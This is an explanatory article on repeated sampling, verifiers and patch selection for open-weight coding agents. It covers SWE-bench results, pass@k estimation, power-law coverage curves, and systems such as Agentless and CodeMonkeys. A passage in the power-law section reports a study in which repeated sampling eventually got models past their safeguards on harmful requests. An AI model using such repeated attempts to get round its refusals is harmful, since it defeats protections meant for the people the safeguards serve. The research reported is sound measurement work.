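# Repeated sampling, verifiers and cheap local inference in open-weight AI agents

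## Coding agents, attempts and measures of success

Repeated sampling means running a language model on the same task many times, each time from a fresh start, and keeping one of the results. A language model's output is partly random, so a model that fails on its first try can succeed on its tenth. It suits tasks whose answers are easier to check than to produce. Programming is the standard example, since anyone can run a program and see what happens. Repeated sampling particularly appeals to people who run a model on their own hardware, because no provider charges them per try or cuts them off.

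Repeated sampling predates today's coding agents. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) presented Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote short Python functions. Codex solved 28.8% of the paper's problems with one try each, and 70.2% when it generated 100 programs per problem and only one had to pass the tests. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) described DeepMind's system for programming contests, which generated up to a million programs per problem, discarded more than 99% of them for failing the example tests, and grouped the rest into clusters to choose a few for submission.

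### Open-weight models and the software around them

A language model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it turns input into output. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control and sell access to the models. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Local inference means running a model on hardware the user owns or controls, with no outside provider. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a developer cannot recall weights once other people have copies, and those people can remove the model's safeguards.

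Open models trail the best closed ones by months. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in mid-2026 that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on security tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

A model on its own only turns text into text, so it cannot open a file or run a test. An agent scaffold is the software that supplies these abilities. The model writes a command, and the scaffold executes it and adds the output to the conversation. The model then reads the conversation and writes its next command. A model working in such a loop is an agent.

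In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) showed that the design of the loop matters a good deal. Their scaffold displays at most 100 lines of a file at a time. If a search returns more than 50 hits, the scaffold withholds them and suggests a narrower query. It also rejects edits that introduce certain errors, such as broken syntax, and shortens older outputs to one line each so that they take up less space in the conversation. With this scaffold, GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the leading models, solved 18.0% of 300 bug-fixing tasks, compared with 11.0% with an ordinary command line.

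Other scaffolds are simpler or give the model less freedom. SWE-bench, the project behind the best-known test of coding agents, now compares models using mini-SWE-agent, a simple loop that gives the model only a command line. *SWE-MILE* (2026) describes Agentless as replacing the open-ended loop with a fixed sequence of locating the fault, repairing it and validating the repair. The choice of scaffold can change a score by ten percentage points. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) cite results for OpenAI's GPT-4o of 23% with SWE-agent and 33.2% with Agentless. A score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold, and comparing one attempt with many isolates the effect of the extra attempts only if both stay the same.

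### From issue to patch

A software task usually begins with an issue, a report that a user files on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. In one issue, a user of SymPy, a Python library for algebra, reported that the function kernS crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1), with an error about a variable that had no value yet.

An agent usually works on an issue like this in much the same order. The scaffold starts a clean, isolated copy of the project and sends the model the text of the issue and a description of its tools. The agent often begins by writing a short script that reproduces the crash, or by searching the project for the relevant function. It then opens the file, changes some lines and runs the script again. Yang and colleagues found that from about the fifth step onward, the agent's most common actions were editing and running code, though it sometimes searched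 again when the output was unexpected. Eventually the agent submits, and the scaffold collects its changes into a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and add. In Yang and colleagues' runs with GPT-4 Turbo, successful attempts took a median of 12 steps, while failed attempts took an average of 21.

The scaffold also has to stop an agent that never finishes. A token budget limits how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may read and write during a task. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own model tests, allows two million tokens of new text and another twenty million that the model rereads from a cache, according to its page *SWE-bench Verified*. After each turn the scaffold shows the model how much of the budget remains, and once the model has passed either limit, the scaffold submits the code as it stands. The isolated copy has no network access, and Epoch AI deletes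 the project history from after the issue because it contains the human fix.

From here on, an attempt means an agent's entire run, from fresh start to submitted answer. Papers also call it a sample, a rollout or a trajectory. An agent that edits a file, runs a script that fails and edits the file again is still on its first attempt. A second attempt starts over with the original code and no memory of the first.

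### Why two attempts differ

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running the model draws one. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens these probabilities before the draw. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 75% and 25% at temperature 1. These become 90% and 10% at temperature 0.5, and about 63% and 37% at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token.

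A single different token early in an attempt can change the rest of it, because each command the agent runs changes what the model reads next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts by three open-weight models on a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks. Attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies.

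Results still varied at temperature 0. Ten runs of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B at that setting, with the same scaffold, each solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks. Such runs should in principle be identical, but rounding in parallel arithmetic and the way a server groups its requests slightly alter the computed probabilities, which can change the token the model picks when two are nearly tied.

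A low temperature is not always the safer choice. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding, solved 31.4% of the tasks per attempt at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at temperature 0, while Devstral-2, a larger model, performed about equally well at both temperatures that Bjarnason and colleagues tried. The best temperature also depends on the number of attempts. For one small version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 worked best with one attempt and 0.8 with a hundred. Higher temperatures produce more varied answers, which helps when there are many attempts because a hundred near-copies of the most likely answer are little more useful than one.

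### SWE-bench and its subsets

Most of the coding evidence comes from SWE-bench, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from real GitHub issues. They gathered about 90,000 pull requests (changes that developers propose to a project) from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue and that altered the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the tasks where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294. The average project has 438,000 lines of code, and the average human fix changes 33 lines.

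Patches are graded with tests the agent never sees. Some of these tests fail on the original code and pass once the bug is fixed. For the kernS issue, the test checks that the function returns the right expression where it used to crash. Other tests already pass on the original code and must still pass, to show that the patch has broken nothing else. A task counts as solved only if all of these tests pass. When the benchmark appeared, the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

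Research on repeated attempts often uses two subsets of SWE-bench. SWE-bench Lite, offered as a cheaper alternative to the full benchmark, has 300 tasks whose human fix stays within one file and makes at most three separate edits. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks that passed human review. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 developers screened 1,699 of the original tasks, with three reviewers for each. OpenAI then removed any task that even one reviewer had marked as seriously vague or unfairly tested, which eliminated 68.3% of those screened. Most of the remaining tasks are small repairs. Brand and Denain report that the reviewers estimated 39% of the Verified tasks would take an experienced engineer under 15 minutes, and another 52% under an hour.

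*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks from the screened set that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests, for example, require a function name that the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. OpenAI also got leading models to reproduce details of the human fixes from memory, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Unfair tests can make a task look unsolvable however many attempts a model gets, while memorised fixes make success more likely than it would be on new code. Comparing the same model's scores with one attempt and with many on the same tasks is probably safer than treating either score as a measure of skill on new bugs.

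### Capture-the-flag tasks

Capture-the-flag competitions are a standard exercise in security research. The organisers hide a string of characters, the flag, where a contestant can reach it only by solving a puzzle, such as deciphering a text. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) uses three collections of these tasks. InterCode CTF has 100 from a contest for high-school students, NYU CTF has 200 from a New York University competition, and Cybench has 40 from four other contests. The agent receives a description and some files, and submits the flag as its answer.

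The flag is a long random string that an agent won't find by chance, so finding it confirms success while the attempt is still under way. An agent repairing SymPy has no such signal.

Many of these puzzles are also resettable, meaning the agent can start again from exactly the same state after a failure. Wei and colleagues call such tasks non-stateful. A file on one's own disk is resettable, but a live website that locks an account after several wrong passwords is not, because failed attempts change the conditions for the next one.

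### Pass@1, pass@k and best@k

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at one issue, producing two correct patches and eight wrong ones. A program then scores the patches and picks a wrong one for the user. The three usual measures give very different scores for this result.

| Measure | Question | Result for this task |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | How likely is a single attempt to be correct? | 0.2 |
| pass@10 | Is at least one of the ten correct? | 1 |
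| best@10 | Is the attempt that the selector chose correct? | 0 |

Benchmarks average these values over all their tasks. Pass@k, which many papers call coverage, is the share of tasks for which at least one of k attempts is correct, even if there is no way to identify the correct one. Researchers usually make more than k attempts and estimate pass@k from how many succeed. Best@k is the share of tasks solved when a selection method picks one of k attempts. It can never exceed pass@k, because a selector can't pick a correct patch if none of the attempts produced one. It can fall below pass@1 if the selector tends to favor plausible but incorrect attempts over correct ones.

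Real agents solve many more tasks when given several attempts than when given one. With one scaffold, Bjarnason and colleagues measured a pass@1 of 34.4% and a pass@5 of 52.9% for DeepSWE-preview, but it solved only 15.5% of the tasks in all five attempts. Selecting among attempts therefore matters on more than a third of the tasks, where five attempts would typically include both successes and failures.

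In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a model that scored three attempts per task on SWE-bench Verified captured about a quarter of the possible improvement over a single attempt. Single attempts succeeded 76.1% of the time on average, at least one of the three was correct for 84.4% of the tasks, and the scoring model chose a correct one for 78.2%. The three attempts came from three different models, however. A weaker model leaves more room for improvement. With 16 attempts per task by Qwen3-32B, *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) reports a success rate of 22.6% for random selection and 51.4% for perfect selection.

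### Oracle verifiers and real ones

A verifier is anything that accepts, rejects or scores an attempt. Picking a correct attempt whenever one exists requires an oracle verifier, which is always right. Benchmarks use their hidden tests as the oracle, despite the flaws OpenAI found. Pass@k is effectively the score of an agent that can use an oracle to choose among k attempts.

Outside a benchmark, there is generally no oracle. The hidden tests for the kernS issue exist because a developer had already fixed the bug and written a test for the fix. Someone with a new bug has the project's existing tests, which did not catch it. They may also have tests that the agent writes or a model trained to judge patches. Any of these can accept a wrong attempt, which is called a false positive. Capture-the-flag tasks are the exception, because the agent can use the flag as an oracle.

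Chen and colleagues measured how many fewer problems a model solves without an oracle. A refined version of Codex solved 37.7% of their problems when it wrote one program for each. When it wrote 100 programs per problem and they used the real tests to choose among them, it solved 77.5%. When they instead chose the program with the highest average probability per token according to the model, it solved 44.5%.

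The same caution applies to the best-known result for an open-weight agent. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) raised the share of SWE-bench Lite issues that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, using the benchmark's hidden tests to identify correct patches. A developer working on an open issue would not have those tests and would still have to find a correct patch among the 250.

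## How repeated attempts raise the share of problems solved

To measure how much extra attempts help, Brown and colleagues ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct 250 times on each of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite, or 75,000 attempts in all. Their scaffold was Moatless Tools, an open-source library that lets a model search a codebase and edit its files. Every attempt used the same model, scaffold and initial instructions. The attempts were fairly short, averaging 9.9 steps in a reanalysis of the published data by Meir, Keidar and colleagues (*More Bang for the Buck*, 2026).

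The instructions never changed, so the attempts varied only because of the sampling temperature. Brown and colleagues tried four temperatures between 1.0 and 1.8 on 50 of the benchmark's issues and chose 1.6, which is high. Choosing the temperature on issues from the benchmark itself may slightly inflate the result.

The model solved 15.9% of issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, passing the best single-attempt score at the time, which was 43%. CodeStory Aide, an agent that combined GPT-4o with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had set that score. The comparison is uneven because Aide submitted one patch per issue, while the 56% is coverage, which counts an issue as solved if any of the 250 patches passes the hidden tests. A user who picked one of those patches at random would solve 15.9% of issues on average.

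### Unreliable tests

The hidden tests were unreliable on 34 of the 300 issues (11.3%), where they could pass a patch on one run and fail the same patch on the next. In 30 of the 34 cases, even the human fix sometimes failed. Two of the issues involve Python sets, which keep their items in no fixed order. The human fixes sort the items first, but some of the model's patches did not, so they passed only when the items happened to come out in the order the test expected.

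Such flaky tests matter more with 250 attempts than with one, because each extra patch is another chance of a lucky pass. Brown and colleagues therefore ran the tests 11 times on each patch for the 34 affected issues and took the majority result. They also repeated the analysis without those issues and report the same trend, though they published that result only as a graph.

A coverage of 56% means the model solved 168 of the 300 issues. Even if those included all 34 flaky issues, it solved 134 of the other 266, or 50%. Meir and colleagues report that single-attempt success on those 266 issues was 14.4%, compared with 15.9% for the full set. The difference implies that about 28% of attempts on flaky issues passed, either because those issues were easier than the rest or because their tests were more lenient. Flaky tests inflate the scores somewhat, but they can't account for a rise of 40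 percentage points.

### Estimating pass@k

An obvious way to measure pass@5 is to make five attempts at every task and count the tasks with at least one success. The result depends heavily on luck, though, and measuring pass@10 would require a new experiment. With N attempts at a task, C of them correct, researchers can instead calculate pass@k for every k up to N. Brown and colleagues used the formula that Chen and colleagues had applied to Codex. For a single task it is

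pass@k = 1 − (N−C choose k) / (N choose k)

Here "N choose k" is the number of groups of k attempts possible from N. The fraction is the share of those groups that contain only wrong attempts, so subtracting it from one gives the share with at least one correct attempt. The benchmark score is the average of this result over all tasks.

The agent that produced two correct patches in ten attempts has a pass@5 of 0.78. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten attempts, and 56 of them use only the eight wrong ones, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252.

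A simpler method is to treat the observed success rate of 20% as the agent's true chance, p, and calculate 1 − (1−p)^5, which gives 0.67. This shortcut is biased towards low results. Suppose an agent's true chance is 20%, so that the correct answer is 0.67, and many researchers each make ten attempts with it. Some will see no successes and others will see four. Their results from the earlier formula will average 0.67, but their results from the shortcut will average only 0.59, because underestimating p lowers the result by more than overestimating p by the same amount raises it.

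### Why the gains shrink

If an agent has a chance p of solving a particular issue on each attempt, and its attempts are independent, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1−p)^k, which shrinks quickly as k grows. At p = 0.2, all ten out of ten attempts fail about 11% of the time, and 50 attempts almost never all fail.

DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt per issue, 29.62% with five and 56% with 250. If every issue had been equally hard for the model, five attempts would have solved 58% and 27 attempts over 99%. The issues must have differed greatly in difficulty.

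To see how mixed difficulty produces this pattern, suppose an agent's chance of solving a benchmark issue on each attempt is 20% for half the issues, 1% for a quarter and zero for the rest.

| Attempts per issue | Solved from the 20% group | Solved from the 1% group | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 0.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 44.6% | 2.4% | 47% |
| 50 | 50.0% | 9.9% | 60% |
| 250 | 50.0% | 23.0% | 73% |

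The agent solves most of the easier half of the issues within ten attempts. By 50 attempts it has solved all of that half, and any further gains come from issues it solves once in a hundred tries. It never solves the last quarter, so the total cannot exceed 75%. If the agent instead had its average success rate of about 10% on every issue, it would solve 66% of them within ten attempts and nearly all within 50.

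In this example, the agent has a 10% chance of solving an issue on its first attempt. If the first ten attempts fail, the chance of solving it on the eleventh is only 2.5%, because the issue probably belongs to one of the harder groups.

### The fitted law

Brown and colleagues looked for a formula that describes the whole curve. For most of their models and tasks, coverage c after k attempts roughly follows

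log(c) ≈ a·k^b

where a and b are constants that they fitted separately for each model and task. Both are negative when coverage rises towards 100%. At k = 1 the formula reduces to log(c) = a, so a sets the starting point, and b sets how quickly the curve climbs from there.

A curve through the SWE-bench Lite results of 15.9% at one attempt and 56% at 250 has a ≈ −1.84 and b ≈ −0.21, using natural logarithms. It predicts coverage of about 27% at five attempts, fairly close to the measured 29.62%. Over this range, each tenfold increase in attempts adds about 17 percentage points, so going from ten attempts to a hundred gains about as much as going from one to ten but takes ten times as many additional attempts.

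Brown and colleagues call the law less exact than the scaling laws that relate a model's training to its performance, and some curves clearly depart from it. The worst fits were on MiniF2F-MATH, a set of mathematical statements that a model must prove in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

They also found that models from the same family, such as Meta's Llama models, have curves of similar shape when the number of attempts is plotted on a logarithmic scale. A weaker model's curve looks like a stronger model's shifted to the right. If the stronger model needs ten times as many attempts to go from solving 20% of the problems to solving 40%, the weaker one also needs about ten times as many, but it starts from a larger number.

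### Where the law comes from

A formula like this, in which a quantity changes in proportion to a fixed power of k, is a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) asked why one appears here, since the chance of continued failure on any single problem falls exponentially, which is much faster than any power law. They confirmed the exponential fall in Brown and colleagues' data for Pythia, a family of small models, on 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. Each problem's curve fell exponentially, while the average across problems followed a power law.

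Their explanation is a tail of very hard problems. As k grows, the agent uses up the easy problems, then the moderately hard ones, then the very hard ones, and at each stage the remaining problems are those with the lowest chances. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b for large k if the share of problems with a success chance near p is proportional to p^(b−1) when p is small. Under mild assumptions the reverse also holds, so a power law in the average implies such a tail. (They write the law as −log(c) ≈ a·k^(−b), with both constants positive. It is the same law as Brown and colleagues' with the signs moved.)

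Meir and colleagues estimate that, for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on the 266 issues with reliable tests, the unsolved share falls in proportion to k^(−0.12), where k is the number of attempts. The theory then implies a heavy tail of hard issues, in which about three quarters of those with a success chance below 1% are also below 0.1%. Doubling the number of attempts removes about 8% of the remaining failures, and halving the failures takes about 320 times as many attempts. If the law held that far, raising coverage from 56% to 78% would take some 80,000 attempts per issue.

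Some sets of problems have no such tail. Schaeffer and colleagues also examined repeated attempts to get AI models past their safeguards with 159 harmful requests. Most of the models followed a power law. Llama 3 8B did not, because every request eventually succeeded within the sampling budget, leaving no nearly impossible ones to slow the rise in the average success rate. Whether the law holds therefore depends on the mix of problems as much as on the model. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that benchmark design partly explains the power law, since designers deliberately choose problems with a range of difficulties. A developer's own bugs may have a different mix of difficulties, so a developer who wants to know how much ten more attempts will help should probably measure it on those bugs.

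The theory suggests a way to make such a forecast with less compute. One can estimate how the chance of success varies from problem to problem and calculate the average curve from that, instead of extending the curve directly. In tests on artificial data with a known exponent, Schaeffer and colleagues' version of this method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the usual error.

A modest number of attempts can't show whether an unsolved problem is hard or impossible. An agent with a 1.2% chance of solving an issue on each attempt has about a 5% chance of failing 250 times in a row. Some of the 44% of issues that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct never solved might have been solved in the next few hundred attempts. Others may have been impossible because their tests were faulty. Brown and colleagues found a similar fault in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Llama-3-70B-Instruct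 found the listed answer to all but one of 128 problems within 10,000 attempts, and the listed answer to that one was wrong.

### Spreading attempts over many issues

A failed attempt suggests that a bug is hard, so the next attempt is usually more useful on a bug with fewer failures. Someone with a long list of bugs can fix more of them this way than by giving each one the same large number of attempts. Meir and colleagues call their version of this strategy Reset-and-Discard. The agent tries every bug once, drops those it has fixed, tries the rest once more, and continues in rounds. The researchers proved that no other way of dividing up the attempts fixes more bugs on average, if the attempts are independent and nobody knows in advance which bugs are hard.

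They then simulated the strategy by reshuffling Brown and colleagues' published attempts on the 266 reliable issues. Solving 10% of them took an average of 182 attempts when the agent worked in rounds, compared with 6,448 when it stayed on each issue until it was solved. For 25%, the figures were 922 and 16,165. The comparison is weak, because few people would let an agent fail hundreds of times on one bug before trying the next. Still, the first gains took few attempts in the simulation, since 922 is about three and a half per issue.

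This strategy requires a way to tell which issues are solved, and the simulation used the hidden tests for this. The advantage remains with an imperfect verifier as long as its false positive and false negative rates add up to less than 100%. The strategy doesn't help someone with a single bug, because they have no other issue to turn to.

### Other tasks, and a complete failure

Brown and colleagues also tested four kinds of task other than SWE-bench Lite, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Gemma-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, solved 0.02% of the programming-contest problems in CodeContests with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. Pythia-160M, which has only 160 million parameters, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 98.44% on the same MATH problems, but the methods the researchers tried for picking an answer without an oracle, including trained reward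 models, stopped improving at around 100 attempts.

The mathematics figures need careful interpretation because the graders checked only the final answer. A model that tries 10,000 times may hit a short numerical answer by luck, despite unsound reasoning. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered a GSM8K problem correctly, and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them. That is reassuring for this model on easy problems, but we can infer little from it about a far weaker model on harder ones, so some of Pythia-160M's 57% may well be lucky guesses.

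A contest program is much harder to guess. Brown and colleagues tried eight Pythia models, with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, and none solved a single CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts. Given unlimited attempts, a model that gives every possible text some probability would eventually write the right program, but that probability can be too small for any realistic number of attempts to succeed. Repeated sampling can bring out an ability that a model shows rarely, but the Pythia models apparently lacked this one, and Brown and colleagues suspect that they were trained on too little code.

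Tests can also reject correct programs, in which case some of the gain from extra attempts is luck. Of the 122 CodeContests problems that came with Python solutions marked as correct, 35 had at least one such solution that failed the problem's own tests. Some of these problems allow several correct outputs, but their tests accept only one. A correct program then passes only if it happens to print the expected output, which is more likely to happen at least once with more attempts.

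### Five cheap attempts against one expensive attempt

Brown and colleagues also compared the cost of the attempts on SWE-bench Lite, using providers' 2024 prices. All three models used Moatless Tools.

| Model | Attempts per issue | Cost per attempt | Issues solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | $0.0072 | 29.62% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | $0.13 | 24.00% | $39 |
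| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | $0.17 | 26.70% | $51 |

Five attempts with DeepSeek, the weaker model, solved more issues than one attempt with either GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for less than a third of the price. But DeepSeek's 29.62% again assumes an oracle, while the other two figures are what a user would have received. A user who picked one of DeepSeek's five patches at random would have solved 15.9% of the issues. A selection method would have had to recover about 59% of the gap between 15.9% and 29.62% to match GPT-4o, and about 79% to match Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model that chose among three attempts in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* recovered about a quarter of the corresponding gap, though on other tasks and with stronger agents.

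The comparison also gives the closed models only one attempt per problem. They would presumably have solved more with five, at five times the price. The saving disappears as the number of attempts grows. At $0.0072 each, the 75,000 attempts behind the 56% figure would have cost $540, more than ten times the cost of a single pass with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On these data, making a few cheap attempts is economical only if there is a good way to choose among them.

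### What open models solve in one attempt now

Newer models have surpassed the scores from 2024. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek reports that its open-weight model V4-Pro solves 80.6% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt. The smaller V4-Flash solves 79.0%, and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from another Chinese developer, solves 80.2%. DeepSeek ran its own models in a simple scaffold with a command line and a file editor, and allowed up to 500 steps per attempt.

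These figures aren't directly comparable with the 56%, because SWE-bench Lite did not go through the human screening used for SWE-bench Verified. The scaffolds and the number of steps they allow also differ. The models have plainly improved a great deal since 2024, but we can't use these figures to calculate exactly how many attempts in 2024 would match one attempt today.

Extra attempts also have little room to help on this benchmark because scores are already near 80%. Epoch AI has estimated that 5–10% of the Verified tasks contain errors and now labels the benchmark "Flawed". If a correct patch cannot pass on most of those tasks, perhaps 10 to 15 points remain for V4-Pro to gain. SWE-bench Pro is harder and leaves more room. V4-Pro solves 55.4% of its tasks in one attempt, Kimi K2.6 58.6% and V4-Flash 52.6%. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes DeepSeek's newer open-weight model as on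 par with leading closed models on several agent benchmarks, including the coding benchmark DeepSWE v1.1 (not the model DeepSWE-preview).

The benchmark SWE-rebench keeps collecting new GitHub issues so that models are less likely to have seen the fixes in training. Its developers run each agent several times and warn that reporting only the best run would overstate a model's ability. On issues filed between January 2 and March 1, 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5 solved 62.8% in one attempt and 70.2% within five, at $0.76 per problem, according to results published by the website AI Productivity. Claude Opus 4.6 led the table with 65.3% in one attempt and also reached 70.2% within five.

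Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)* lists results for an earlier set of issues, on which all the models scored lower. GLM-5 went from 42.1% with one attempt to 50% with five, Kimi K2.5 from 37.9% to 50%, and GLM-4.7 from 41.3% to 56.3%. The older GLM-4.7 did slightly worse than GLM-5 with one attempt but better with five. The five-attempt scores in the table are all multiples of 1/48, which suggests a set of 48 issues, so GLM-4.7's lead of about six points amounts to three issues and may be chance. But a model whose attempts vary more can in principle overtake a steadier one when both get more attempts, and single-attempt scores would not show this.

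Allowing five attempts instead of one now increases the number of solved issues by a much smaller percentage than in 2024. It nearly doubled DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's score on SWE-bench Lite, but raised the scores of newer open models (GLM-5, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5) on SWE-rebench by between 12% and 36%. The share of failures removed has changed much less, from 16% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct to between 14% and 26% for the newer models. This similarity may be partly coincidental because the benchmarks differ, but it suggests that repeated attempts still help better models, provided that something can identify the attempt that worked.

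## Choosing a solution by running tests

A developer who has no hidden tests can use two other kinds. The project's existing tests show whether a patch has broken something that used to work, and the model that writes the patches can also write tests that reproduce the reported fault. A program then runs every candidate patch against every test and keeps the patches that pass the most. If several remain, it takes a vote or uses a model to compare them.

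### Old tests and new ones

*Agentless* (2024) describes an early version of this procedure, which several later systems follow. The scaffold has GPT-4o write 40 patches for each of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite. To choose one patch per issue, it first runs all the project's tests on the unpatched code and notes which pass. A patch that makes one of these tests fail has probably broken something. But some of them check behaviour that fixing the issue should change, so Agentless has the model identify those and ignores them. It runs the remaining tests, its regression tests, on every patch and keeps the patches with the fewest failures.

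When a model chooses which regression tests to run, it can include an irrelevant test that eliminates a correct patch or omit a test that would have caught a patch that breaks existing behavior, according to the survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025).

Regression tests can't show that a patch fixes the bug, because they passed while the bug was still there. So Agentless also has the model write 40 reproduction tests for each issue, which should fail on the current code and pass once the bug is gone. Agentless discards the tests that don't detect the bug in the unpatched code and keeps the most common remaining test. It then rejects patches that fail this test, unless they all fail, in which case it ignores the test. Finally, it removes differences in spacing and comments and submits the most common remaining patch.

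Voting alone solved 77 of the 300 issues. Adding regression tests raised this to 81, and adding reproduction tests raised it to 96, at about $0.25 per issue. Perfect selection would have solved 126. The reproduction tests brought most of the gain even though many of them were wrong. Agentless had a test that detected the fault in the unpatched code for 213 issues, but 119 of these tests still failed when the researchers applied the human fix.

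Later systems filter the tests more carefully. *SWE-Tester* (2026), which trains open models to write reproduction tests, generates 32 candidates per issue and discards any that introduce their own errors, such as a failed import. *DPIAgent* (2026) has a model draft three patches and prefers tests that fail on the original code but pass with most of the patches. A test that fails with all three patches is more likely to be wrong, although the patches may all be wrong instead.

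The final vote can also choose the wrong patch, because a correct patch that appears once among 40 loses to a wrong one that appears five times. Agentless did not improve beyond about 40 patches, because later ones could rarely change the winner. The developers of Trae, another coding agent, abandoned their original voting method when its results got worse with more samples, according to *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025).

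### CodeMonkeys step by step

*CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025), from the same team as *Large Language Monkeys*, describes an agent built to make many attempts and choose among them. The team ran it on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, with ten attempts per issue. The agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for most of the work and an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, for the initial reading.

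That reading is necessary because most of the projects run to millions of tokens, more than Claude could process at once. Qwen reads every Python file outside the test folders and summarises those it classifies as relevant to the issue. Claude ranks the relevant files by importance three times, and CodeMonkeys combines the rankings and passes on the top files, up to 128,000 tokens. For 92.6% of the issues, these included every file that the human fix changed. All ten attempts share the same files, so Qwen reads each project only once per issue. Repeating the reading for every attempt would have made it the most expensive stage.

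Each attempt then begins with a test, which Claude writes from the issue alone. The test is a script that tries to reproduce the fault and reports whether it is present. CodeMonkeys runs the script on the unpatched code and gives Claude the output, and Claude either rewrites the script or approves it. First drafts often crash or have configuration errors. Claude can usually correct these without seeing the project's code, so the prompts stay short and cheap.

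Next, Claude receives the relevant files and the test, and writes a patch. CodeMonkeys runs the test with and without the patch, and Claude can then revise the patch, revise the test or approve both. Claude needs the option to revise the test because some tests fail no matter what the code does. It gets at most eight responses for the test and eight for the patch. CodeMonkeys makes ten attempts at each issue at temperature 0.5, producing ten patches and ten tests.

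To choose a patch, CodeMonkeys runs all ten tests on all ten patches and keeps the three patches that pass the most, preferring shorter ones in a tie. Claude then writes a new test to distinguish the three, sees the results, and either writes another test or picks a winner. Ehrlich and colleagues also tried simpler methods. Asking Claude to pick the best of all ten patches worked less well than counting test passes. Asking it to choose among the top three worked better than counting alone, and letting it also write new tests worked best.

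At least one of the ten patches was correct for 69.8% of the issues. Choosing a patch at random would have solved 45.8%, and CodeMonkeys solved 57.4%, so its selection method achieved slightly less than half of the possible improvement over random choice. CodeMonkeys did not use the projects' existing tests, which might have helped.

The researchers then used the final selection stage on patches from five different systems, including CodeMonkeys itself. The selected patches solved 66.2% of the issues, compared with 62.8% for the best of the five systems alone. But choosing randomly among the five patches would have solved 60.9%, and perfect selection would have solved 80.8%, so this time selection recovered only about a quarter of the gap between random and perfect selection.

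Running the models for the main experiment cost $2,291.90, or $4.58 per issue.

| Stage | Model | Cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading every file | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | $334.02 | 14.6% |
| Ranking the relevant files | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $19.92 | 0.9% |
| Writing tests | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $439.99 | 19.2% |
| Writing patches | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $1,366.02 | 59.6% |
| Choosing a patch | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $131.95 | 5.8% |

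The Qwen figure is an estimate of what it would cost to rent a machine for about 40 hours. The researchers ran the model on a similar machine of their own, with eight Nvidia L40S graphics cards. Writing patches cost the most, largely because every prompt included the relevant files.

Choosing a patch was cheap, but the system first had to generate ten patches for each issue. If we divide the cost of writing tests and patches evenly among the ten attempts, a single attempt at every issue would have cost about $535, including the cost of reading files, and solved 229 issues on average. The full system solved 287, so each additional issue cost roughly $30.

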